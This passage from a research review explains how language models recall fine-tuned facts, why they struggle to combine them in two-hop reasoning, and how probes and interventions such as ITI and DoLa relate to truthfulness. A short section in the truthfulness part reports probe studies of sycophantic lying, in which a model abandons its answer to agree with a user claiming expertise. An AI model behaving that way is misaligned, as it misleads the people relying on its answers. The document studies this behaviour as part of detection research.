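Four of the five count as correct, but the model would have given the right name in only one. "Uta" is an unusual name, so its place in the top five probably reflects something the model learned. With a common name, a hit could be luck, since fine-tuning also makes actors' first names more likely predictions at the last token. Luck can't plausibly explain a score of 53%, but that figure isn't the share of questions Gemma would answer correctly by recall alone.

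### Separating the format from the fact

Fine-tuning on thousands of film sentences teaches a model the format of such sentences as well as who appeared with whom. A graft could therefore work because it supplies the format. To separate the effect of the format from that of the facts, Nief and colleagues compared a "task model" with a "relation model".

The experiment used the reversal curse, a known weakness of language models. A model trained on "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" usually can't complete the same sentence when it starts with Cage. The task model was trained on each pair of actors in only one order, and the relation model on both. Given the other order, the task model can predict that a co-star's name should follow, but not which one. Weights that make it answer correctly should therefore carry the missing fact and not just the format. The separation isn't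 perfect, because the task model was still trained on the two names together.

This comparison also allowed them to test parts of a layer. Leaving out normalization, a layer changes its input x in two steps:

z = x + A(x)O

output = z + MLP(z)

A(x) is the information that the attention heads collect from other positions. The output matrix O transforms A(x), and the result is added to the residual stream. Other attention matrices determine which positions the heads attend to and what information they collect.

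Nief and colleagues moved different parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, moving only O and the MLPs worked nearly as well as moving all the attention weights and the MLPs. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers (the top four of Llama's 16). The MLPs alone were not enough, since leaving out O lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama.

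Nief and colleagues conclude that O learns to trigger recall in the MLPs above it. But O might also add part of the answer itself, and they didn't try to interpret what the matrices had learned. The abstract of *Dynamic Weight Grafting* mentions only the MLPs as where the model extracts the fact, which leaves out one of the more surprising results.

A further experiment combined three models, starting with the original model, which had learned neither the format nor the facts. At the first actor's name, the researchers added attention weights from the task model. At the last token, in the upper half of the layers, they added the task model's attention weights except O, which came from the relation model along with the MLPs. This recovered about 63% of performance. No weights at the actor's name had been trained on the reversed fact, so the upper layers could supply it at the last token, provided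 that attention had learned the task at both positions.

Geva and colleagues found that blocking attention damages recall more than disabling MLPs does. This is compatible with the new result, because blocking attention stops information about the subject from reaching the last token, while the comparison between the task and relation models leaves that transfer working and tests what else recall requires. O is also part of attention, so the new result fits their finding that some attention heads link subjects to answers through their own weights.

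The evidence for the last quarter of the layers comes from only two small models. Recall in the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia, was too weak to support the same conclusion. Nief and colleagues suspect that newer models have more expressive attention, but the four models also differ in their training data and several parts of their design.

### Less repetition and more natural text

Nief and colleagues lowered the learning rate by a factor of ten and added 10,000 examples of web text and film reviews to the training data. In Gemma, the overall pattern stayed the same, but each of the two routes restored less by itself. Heavy repetition may therefore be part of the reason one route was sometimes enough.

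The researchers saw the same weakening when they trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewritten versions of each article. Using the fine-tuned weights at both the actor's name and the last token still restored almost all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else restored none. Each route alone was so weak that the researchers also reported whether the answer was in the top 50 tokens. This test is less clean than those using invented data because Gemma may have seen some information about the films before their release.

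All the tests ask for a fact directly, and Nief and colleagues report no error bars. Larger models may also behave differently.

### Which layer holds the fact?

These fine-tuned facts probably have no single location. The same fact can depend on weights that act at the subject's name and on others that act several words later. If either set is enough on its own, the model still gives the answer when the other is removed.

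Direct evidence supports describing recall as the late-layer route, but not enrichment as the early-layer one. When Nief and colleagues used fine-tuned weights at the actor's name, they used them in every layer. They also used the fine-tuned model's initial token vectors, so some of the new association might lie below the first layer. The idea that enrichment happens in the lower layers comes from work on facts learned in original training.

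Even there, recalling a fact may take more than one layer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject's name. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they skipped as many layers as they could and filled the gaps with vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. Most facts needed several layers, often with unneeded ones between them, and the last needed layer was usually in the early-to-middle part of the model.

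For most facts, Hochman and colleagues also found at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the first. They suggest that an edit succeeds by changing a necessary step in this process, which need not be where the model stores the fact. That would help explain why tracing predicts editing success so poorly. But the alternatives appeared only when the researchers forced the model to skip layers, so the model may not use them normally.

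The balance between routes can also depend on the kind of fact. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied how a time reference in the prompt affects facts such as a person's job or sports team. The reference could influence the answer through the subject's tokens or by a more direct route. Depending on the model, the share that went through the subject differed by 29 to 44 percentage points between facts about positions held, political or otherwise, and facts about sports team membership. Weakening the route through the subject did not measurably strengthen the direct one in any of the four models. These routes carry information about time, not newly trained facts, but the difference between kinds of fact is a reason not to assume that film casts are typical.

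Two routes would also help explain why the Norvessa facts were learned best with adapters in every layer. Only this setup could change both how the lower layers process the subject's name and how the upper layers retrieve the answer at the last token.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because grafting measures where changing the weights changes the answer, not where training works best. The grafted weights were trained alongside all the others. If the upper layers had been frozen from the start, the lower ones might have learned a stronger form of enrichment to compensate. Training each group of layers separately, then comparing the result with a graft of the same layers from a fully fine-tuned model, could test this.

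## Why can a model state a newly trained fact but fail to reason with it?

A language model can reason with a fact without writing out the steps only if the fact appears in an early enough layer and in a form that later layers can use. Fine-tuning guarantees neither, because it only trains the model to produce the right words. Experiments show fairly consistently that a new fact in the lower or middle layers can start a chain of reasoning, and that one in the top layers can finish it. Results are less consistent on whether depth is the main obstacle, and one proposed fix failed in another group's tests.

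*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* illustrates the problem with an invented woman, Lena Hart, who becomes a citizen of a new country. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model until it names Japan as that country, then asks, "Who is the head of state of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of?" This is a two-hop question, with one hop from Lena Hart to Japan and another from Japan to its emperor. Japan, which the question never names, is the bridge entity.

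Suppose a model has 32 layers and uses layers 10 to 20 to get from a country to its head of state. To answer a two-hop question about the head of state of a person's country, it must get "Japan" into the residual stream before those layers have finished. If fine-tuning has only taught layers 25 to 32 to produce "Japan", the model can still name the person's country, because that requires no further lookup. But on the two-hop question, "Japan" appears only after the layers that could have used it have run. The model can get around this by writing "Japan" down as an intermediate step (chain of thought), because the word is then processed from the first layer onwards.

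Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models recalled each fact perfectly and could usually combine two of them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they answered without writing the steps.

### Hopping too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Hopping Too Late* that the first hop can finish too late. They studied facts that models had learned in their original training, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed prompts that a model could complete without "Imagine" or without "the performer of", since the model might have guessed those answers.

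To find the layer at which each entity appears, researchers copied vectors from the two-hop prompt into a second prompt that gets the model to describe what a vector represents. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first became readable at the end of "Imagine", at layer 8.9 on average. The final answer first became readable at the last token, at layer 13.5 on average. When the model failed even though it could state both facts separately, these averages rose to layer 11.9 for the bridge and 17.2 for the answer. The averages cover only the prompts where the method found the entity, which was 46% of prompts for the bridge.

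In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later when the model failed than when it succeeded. In the other two, Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed, so a late bridge can't explain every failure.

Biran and colleagues then tried giving the model more layers of processing. Their method, back-patching, saves a vector from a higher layer, runs the prompt again and puts the vector into a lower layer at the same token, so the layers in between can process it a second time. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the token. However, they counted a prompt as fixed if any of hundreds of layer pairs worked, so they treat back-patching as a way to analyse models, not as a practical way to answer questions.

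### Early layers for the first hop, late layers for the second

If depth matters, the best layer for a new fact should depend on which hop it supplies. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested this by fine-tuning OLMo-7B, a 32-layer model, on two small datasets. Each paired 20 invented people with 20 real cities:

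| Dataset | New fact | Question after training | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-hop | John Doe lives in Tokyo | What do people in John Doe's city speak? | Japanese |
| Second-hop | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe | Who is mayor of the city that contains Sensoji temple? | John Doe |

The model already knew that people in Tokyo speak Japanese and that the temple is there. It never saw the two-hop questions during training.

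Feng and colleagues divide the work of answering between three kinds of component. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components prepare the input that retrieves it, and downstream components turn what comes out into the answer. To identify them, the researchers measured the log-probability R of the right answer. For a component C, such as one MLP,

informative score = R(original model with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(original model)

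downstream score = R(original model with C's output for its fine-tuned input) − R(original model)

The informative score measures the effect of a small weight graft. The downstream score keeps C's original weights but gives C the input it would receive if the layers below had their fine-tuned weights. The upstream score measures how much more C's output matters once the layers above have their fine-tuned weights. Calculating all these scores exactly would take many runs, so the researchers used linear approximations.

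The informative components were mainly early-to-middle-layer MLPs at the person's name for first-hop facts, and mainly late MLPs at the last token for second-hop facts. Late attention heads also stored some of the information, consistent with the grafting evidence that the new answer doesn't depend on MLPs alone.

The researchers then froze some layers before fine-tuning. The scores below are the right answer's average rank among the 20 options, where 0 is best and random guessing would average 9.5.

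| Layers trained | First-hop fact | First-hop question | Second-hop fact | Second-hop question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

Training either group of layers gave perfect direct recall of the facts, so a recall test alone would not have shown that each group supported only one kind of reasoning. Training only the last eight layers gave better second-hop answers than training all 32.

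The "early" group in this experiment covers three quarters of the model, so the result doesn't show that the bottom layers are best for first-hop facts. The scores are also less strict than accuracy, since the model only had to rank the answer above 19 others. Feng and colleagues found that two-hop performance depended heavily on the learning rate, even among rates at which the model learned the facts themselves. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed weaker effects.

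In a variation of the experiment, the researchers trained all 32 layers and then reset the first 24 to their original weights. The average rank of the first-hop facts rose to 5.10, so the last eight layers had not fully learned them. Yet those eight layers learned the same facts perfectly when they were the only ones trained. They seem to learn more when the lower layers can't change, so a graft from a fully fine-tuned model can underestimate what a group of layers would learn if trained alone.

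*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a different method. The researchers used ROME to edit one fact at a time in GPT-J at four different layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to rephrased questions about the new fact and to two-hop questions that use it.

| Edited layer | First-hop fact recalled | First-hop fact used | Second-hop fact recalled | Second-hop fact used |
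|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Use of first-hop facts fell partly because edits at layer 20 often failed on a rephrased question, leaving the model with fewer facts to reason with. But use also fell relative to recall, from about 31% of the recall score at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20. The second-hop results are more convincing, because use of the fact more than doubled while recall fell by almost two thirds.

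A developer rarely knows which hop a fact will supply, so one could put copies of it at several depths. When He and colleagues edited six layers between 5 and 20, average two-hop accuracy rose to 31.6%, from 16.1% with layer 5 alone. All of the gain came from second-hop facts. Editing six layers also did serious damage. In a separate test, the score for leaving similar subjects' facts unchanged fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's text became much more repetitive.

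### Moving a fact to another layer

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* studies a harder case, in which both facts needed for the answer are newly trained. For example, the model is trained on separate questions to answer that IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It is then tested on which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. With rank-8 LoRA adapters in every layer, Qwen-2.5-7B learned 99.6% of the facts but answered only 12.4% of the questions that combined two of them.

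The researchers looked for usable copies of the missing fact with a method they call self-patching:

1. They run the chained question and save the vectors at the first entity, here "embryo", after every layer.
2. They run the same question again, but replace the vectors at one target layer with those saved from a source layer.
3. They let the model finish and check its answer.
4. They repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

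Self-patching raised accuracy from 12.4% to 50.4% without adding any outside information. But as in back-patching, an answer counted as correct if any pair of layers worked, and 28 layers give 784 possible pairs. The researchers could identify the best pair only by knowing the answer, so 50.4% is an upper limit on what moving these vectors could achieve, not the accuracy of a usable method.

To check whether any disturbance would help, the researchers inserted vectors from an unrelated question, which gave 19.4%. This makes it less likely that chance had a large effect, but the comparison is uneven because the control was run once per layer, which allowed 28 chances at the right answer, compared with 784 for self-patching. Asking the model to write out two steps gave 39.0% with no search.

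The positions of the successful source and target layers are better evidence than the overall score. The best target layers were in the middle and late target layers never helped, which fits the idea that the second hop needs its information by a certain depth. The best source layers formed two clusters, one early and one late. Since moving a vector from an early layer to the middle also helps, late arrival can't fully explain the failure. The paper suggests that fine-tuning stores the information in early and late layers without connecting it to the computation in between.

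Training may stop before it makes that connection. Once the model can answer the single-fact questions, the loss is close to zero, so further training changes the weights very little. The researchers trained the model separately on the facts behind each question and examined the runs in which it eventually answered the chained question. When the model first memorized the facts, patching some pair of layers already produced the chained answer in 73% of the Llama-3.1-8B runs and 63% of the Qwen runs, while the unpatched model could answer in only 12% and 5%.

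To make the connection during training, they added a second term to the loss:

loss = answer loss + λ × ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_middle and h_late are vectors at the entity's name, taken halfway and three quarters of the way up the stack of layers. λ sets the weight of the new term. The calculation treats h_late as fixed, so training moves h_middle toward h_late. The method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), needs no two-hop questions and no patching afterwards.

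LRSD raised accuracy on chained questions from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in LLaMA-3.2-3B, while the models still recalled about 98% of the facts. It achieved these gains without choosing layers separately for each question, but both models still failed on more than four in five chained questions.

It's also unclear whether LRSD works by moving information from later layers to earlier ones. In a pilot on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 toward layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. The benefit may come partly from making an entity's vectors more similar across layers.

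### Saying "Japan" and reading "Japan"

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* argues that the main problem with fine-tuning is the form in which the model learns the fact. Fine-tuning trains the model to output "Japan" as an answer, but the second hop of reasoning needs a vector like the one the model produces when it processes the word "Japan" in a sentence.

Two-hop questions are easy after fine-tuning if the new fact is the second hop, because the answer is the word the model was trained to say. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered 81–89% of these questions correctly. The main tests therefore used 213 questions in which the new fact is the first hop and leads to one the model may already know. The model answered 30% of those correctly after ordinary fine-tuning.

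To find where the second hop reads its bridge, the study took the model's vector for an entity from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan" and put it at the end of a description like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B this intervention worked best at layers 2–10 and failed in late layers. A separate test blocked attention to the bridge from a chosen layer upward. Blocking it from layer 24 of 28 left almost all correct answers intact. The second hop thus seems to start reading the bridge in the middle layers and continue until about layer 24.

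After fine-tuning, the vector there still didn't look like Japan. The study measured its distance from the model's normal reading of the new entity as

distance = ‖h_bridge − h_entity‖² / ‖h_entity‖²

At layer 24, the median distance was 0.70 before the new fact was added and 0.79 afterwards. In 62% of the questions, the bridge was still no closer to the new entity than to the old one. This explains some strange mistakes. For example, a model taught that gelato comes from Portugal gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin. Another common mistake was to repeat the new fact, such as answering "England" when asked for a head of state.

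Replacing only this vector with the right entity's raised accuracy on the reasoning questions, phrased as sentences to complete, from 21–28% across various fine-tuning methods to 54–55% in Qwen2.5-7B. Inserting the vector of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. Unlike self-patching, this test doesn't search hundreds of layer pairs for a success, but it requires knowing the bridge entity.

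The proposed training method, read-equivalent writing, builds the correction into the weights:

loss = answer loss + 3 × (read loss + keep loss)

The read loss is the distance defined above, measured at the end of descriptions such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". The keep loss holds the same descriptions of three other people where they were, so that they don't all become Japanese. Neither term uses two-hop questions. These are the percentages of the 213 questions answered correctly:

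| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LRSD | Read-equivalent writing | Model's own facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 | 23 | 71 | 54 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 | 11 | 62 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30 | 25 | 63 | 52 |

The last column is the original model's accuracy on the same chains with its original facts. Surprisingly, a new fact can work better than an old one, but models often fail to form a clear bridge for facts from original training too. Inserting the right entity into the unedited Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy on the sentence-completion questions from 51% to 68%.

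The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response to either of two phrasings of the question. Under a stricter score, accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B fell to 15% for ordinary fine-tuning, 50% for read-equivalent writing and 35% for the model's own facts, but the ranking stayed the same. The training descriptions also resemble parts of the test questions, but accuracy was 69% on questions that contained none of those descriptions word for word.

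In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the target and kept the layer, loss weight and descriptions the same, to separate the effect of the vector's form from that of its depth. Pulling the bridge toward the vector that makes the model output "Japan" gave 22–23% across the three models, below ordinary fine-tuning. Pulling it toward the token's input vector gave 25–27%. So it isn't enough for training to put something related to Japan at the right depth.

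*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) gives some independent evidence that the form of the training text matters. It compares LLaMA and Gemma models fine-tuned on two kinds of text containing the same sort of facts. Models trained on narrative text answered simple questions but did poorly on reasoning tasks, apparently because they had learned which words occur together. Models trained on text that referred to the facts less directly did reasonably well on both.

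### Why LRSD fails in the later tests

LRSD helped in all four models in its own study but did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in all three models above. Both studies used λ = 1 and the same relative depths, so those settings don't explain the disagreement.

One likely cause is damage to the model. After LRSD, Llama-3-8B kept only 7% of its correct answers about unrelated facts, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model in that state would fail two-hop questions however well it had learned the new fact. The original study trained one adapter on 1,000 facts together, so training had to keep many subjects distinct. The later tests trained each adapter on a single fact for 40 passes, and because LRSD has no equivalent of the keep loss, little would stop it from distorting the middle layers for every other subject. A smaller λ might have done less damage, but the later tests used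 only one value.

The questions also differ: LRSD's own tests used obscure biomedical facts, with both hops new, while the later tests replaced a known fact and relied on a second hop learned in original training. If fine-tuning has stored only the output word in the late layers, copying the late vector into the middle layers won't produce the entity that an existing second hop needs. That would support the wrong-form explanation, but the damage makes it impossible to tell how much of the failure that explanation accounts for.

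Neither study tested its method on the other's questions, so read-equivalent writing and LRSD have not been compared on equal terms. The evidence clearly favours read-equivalent writing for replacing a fact about a familiar kind of entity. LRSD's results on chaining two new facts are only modest, and read-equivalent writing has not been tested on the same data.

### Is the model missing practice?

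Another explanation is that models have had too little practice at combining facts without writing out the steps. Ordinary training seems to provide little of this practice. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on a question about birth years that it calls arguably the simplest two-hop question. Every model was nearly perfect on the one-hop version, but only the 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% on the two-hop version.

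A model that learns to combine facts about some people may not be able to do so for others. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on questions that combine facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. This helped the models answer new questions about people who had appeared in such examples, but never about people who hadn't, even when the model could recall 97% of the single facts.

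Experiments on small models suggest that a model mainly needs practice using a fact as the second hop. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 symbolic facts, but kept 5% of the facts out of every two-hop training example. The model eventually learned to use a left-out fact as the first hop, but never as the second. In their account, the lower layers retrieve the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers only learn to turn that answer into output. They never learn to take the first hop's answer, called the bridge, and look up another fact about it.

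This would reconcile Karmim and colleagues' result with Feng and colleagues' success on invented people. OLMo had no practice with John Doe, but its original training data probably included many texts that required the step from Tokyo to Japanese. It only had to connect a new first hop to a well-practised second one. The biomedical questions, where the second hop was also new, were much harder.

Feng and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. They assigned the tiger to Tokyo, so that the invented fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies that John Doe is linked to the tiger. They trained OLMo on such facts and their implications for 80 people, then on only the facts for 20 others. If the model had learned the first 80 facts before or alongside their implications, it could usually work out the implications for the new people. It did much worse if it had seen all the implications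 first, although the sentences were the same. Presumably a model learns to extract a fact only if it has already stored that fact when the implication appears.

Once a model has this ability, more practice questions do not reliably fix the problem. In the tests of read-equivalent writing, models trained with CaKE, which adds specially written reasoning examples for every new fact, correctly answered 27–34% of the 213 questions, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained on two-hop questions they had written themselves answered 34–38%. The form of the bridge therefore seems to be a bigger problem than lack of practice when a new first hop leads to a familiar second one.

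Changing the architecture can reduce the need for practice by letting a model use the same layers for both hops. When Zhang and colleagues ran a shared set of layers twice, the model could use 97% of the left-out facts as second hops. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a looped transformer answered almost no questions whose bridge had never appeared in a two-hop example. Passing the bridge to the second loop as an input token largely solved this when the model trained only on answers. When it trained on every token, as language models normally do, accuracy rose and then fell. Repeating the layers provides enough computation for the second hop, but the bridge must be in a form those layers can use.

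### Depth and form in the choice of adapter site

Depth and form are hard to separate because changing a low layer often improves both. AlphaEdit, an editing method that changes early MLPs at the subject's name, has no term for the bridge in its objective. In Qwen2.5-7B it still reached 53% on the 213 questions, close to the score on facts the model already knew, and brought the bridge much closer to the new entity than fine-tuning did. When the new fact was the second hop, it answered only 9% of questions correctly. The layer-freezing and ROME experiments showed the same pattern, so depth also matters.

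The clearest test of adapter depth uses facts given in the prompt rather than facts stored in the weights. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of D. An adapter at layer 14 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%. Most of the additional computation happened in the frozen middle layers above the adapter. Moving the adapter from layer 20 to layer 21 cut the longest chain the model could reliably follow from 20.5 lines to 5.2. An adapter can evidently improve reasoning by changing the input to later layers, but only if it comes before the layers that do the reasoning.

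LRSD and read-equivalent writing both used adapters in every layer for stored facts, so neither study shows whether a few early or middle adapters would be enough. The reading window suggests a limit for late adapters. In Llama-3-8B, the second hop finishes reading its bridge at about layer 18 of 32. Adapters in the top quarter of the model, where the Norvessa facts were easiest to learn, start at layer 24. They could teach the model to say that Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan, but they would act too late to change which country the second hop reads.

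## Are there layers for truthfulness, and does training them help?

A simple classifier can often separate true statements from false ones using vectors from a language model's middle layers. Training the attention heads where such classifiers do well raises scores on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness, but training randomly chosen heads produces most of the same gain. The gain carries over only weakly to other tests of factual knowledge, so it probably comes mainly from a change in which answers the model prefers.

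### What TruthfulQA measures

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to catch "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model gives because similar claims are common in its training text. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. Larger models were generally less truthful. The best version of GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

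Researchers now report three main scores:

- **Generation:** The model writes an answer, and a judge decides whether it is truthful and whether it is informative.
- **MC1:** The model assigns a probability to each of several reference answers, only one of which is true. It gets the point if the true one ranks first.
- **MC2:** There are several true reference answers, and the score is the share of probability that goes to them:

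MC2 = Σ P(true answers) / Σ P(all reference answers)

A model can improve on these measures without learning any new facts. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting a falsehood, so a model that always says "No comment" gets a perfect truthfulness score. Many studies therefore multiply the truthfulness score by the informativeness score. A model may also become more likely to state facts it already stores, or it may learn what the benchmark's true answers tend to look like, since the same three people wrote them all.

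Two outside researchers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers, although Lin and colleagues suspect that the outsiders were mistaken in some cases. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA for models that had seen none of its questions, and warned that giving a model examples would probably overstate its truthfulness elsewhere. All the methods below train or tune on some of its questions. Their scores come from older models and are useful for comparing methods, but not for judging what current models can do.

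### Where a probe can tell true from false

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a linear probe at every layer of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward.

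But when the researchers applied the probes from layers 4–10 to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC fell to about 0, meaning the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. A probe that only detects whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake, because in a true negated statement they don't. In the middle layers, probes trained on the positive statements also worked on the negated ones. High accuracy at an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer represents truth.

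The best layer to probe also depends on the claim. Probes for arithmetic and for statements about how many of five cities are in a given country became accurate in much later layers than probes for simple facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The prompt matters too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best direction for separating true from false became almost perpendicular to the original one.

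Other studies found that probes transfer better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, in more capable models, probes trained on simple statements worked well on logical variations of them and on short question answering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using vectors from layer 33 of 80.

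Their probes failed on sycophantic lying (AUROC about 0.55), in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so the model has a shared direction, but a probe trained on only one kind may not find it. Fine-tuning can also change what a probe detects. In the base version of the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

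None of this shows that the model uses these directions to choose its answers. Ying and colleagues tested that by adding directions to layer 15 of Llama-8B and asking it 1,024 factual questions. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the best direction for detecting falsehoods may be a bad one for preventing them.

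### Inference-Time Intervention

Inference-Time Intervention, or ITI, tries to make a model more truthful by changing the outputs of a few attention heads as it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed it on LLaMA-7B. It works as follows:

1. The researchers join each TruthfulQA question to its true and false reference answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and record every head's output at the last token.
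2. For each head, they fit a linear probe to four fifths of the pairs and test it on the rest.
3. They select the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 in their main setting.
4. For each selected head, they find the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
5. As the model generates an answer, they shift the head's output in that direction at every token:

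o′ = o + ασθ

Here o is the head's output, θ is the direction, σ is how much the outputs normally vary along θ, and α sets the strength of the shift.

The most accurate probe, on a head in layer 14, reached 83.3%, while probes on many other heads were near chance. The most informative heads were mainly in the early to middle layers. Li and colleagues found that probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's written answers, and suggest that the model has information about what is true that its answers don't reflect. This may be true, but the size of the gap is misleading because random guessing would give a probe 50% accuracy, while the model has to write a true answer from scratch. Li and colleagues also split the data by question-answer pair, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test sets.

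Fitted on 5% of the questions, ITI raised the combined truthful-and-informative score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%. ITI barely changed the model's ranking of the reference answers (MC1 rose from 25.7% to 25.9%), so it seems to have affected how the model wrote answers more than which answers it assigned high probability.

Some of the gain in truthfulness also came with a loss of informativeness. In Vicuna, a fine-tuned LLaMA, ITI raised the truthful score from 55.6% to 88.6% and the combined score from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the truthful score implies that the informative score fell from about 93% to 84%. Li and colleagues found that the model said "I have no comment" more often as they increased the strength of the shift.

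They compared their chosen direction with random ones, which had almost no effect. They also compared shifting their chosen heads with shifting all heads, which worked less well, but they did not try random heads. Wang and Veitch later did, and found that optimizing the edit for each location removed the chosen heads' advantage.

### DoLa

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, use depth without choosing any heads or changing any weights. They noticed that when LLaMA-7B predicts an easy word, its prediction often settles by the middle layers, but when it predicts a name or date, the prediction is still changing near the top. Their method, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", favours the tokens that gain probability late. For each new token:

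1. It applies the model's output step to the last layer and to a set of earlier layers, which gives a probability distribution for each.
2. It picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the last one.
3. It discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer.
4. It scores each remaining token x by how much its probability has grown:

score(x) = log P_last(x) − log P_early(x)

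DoLa raised the combined generation score by roughly 12 to 17 points in four sizes of LLaMA. The results for the 33-billion-parameter model show how much refusals can distort the truthful score:

| LLaMA-33B | Truthful | Informative | Combined | "No comment" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal decoding | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
| Contrast with a smaller model | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |
| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |

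Contrasting LLaMA-33B with a smaller model gave it a high truthfulness score, mostly because it refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. DoLa made it less truthful by the benchmark's definition but much more useful. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the original model declined to comment, which counted as truthful. With DoLa, it answered that they make it harder to hide, which counted as false.

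DoLa does not identify a particular layer for truth either. On TruthfulQA, the best early layers to contrast with were always in the highest group Chuang and colleagues tried, such as the upper half of LLaMA-7B. On reasoning tasks and a test with longer factual passages, the best layers were in the lowest group. Chuang and colleagues attribute this difference to the mix of words in the answers, since long passages contain many words that don't depend on facts.

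### Does it matter which heads are trained?

ITI calculates its shifts from averages. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, learn them by training, in two stages:

1. They multiply each head's output by trainable scaling factors, z′ = (1 + A) ⊙ z, and train these for the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them small. They then keep the heads whose factors changed most.
2. They discard the scaling factors and train an offset vector v for each chosen head, so that z′ = z + v. All the original weights stay frozen.

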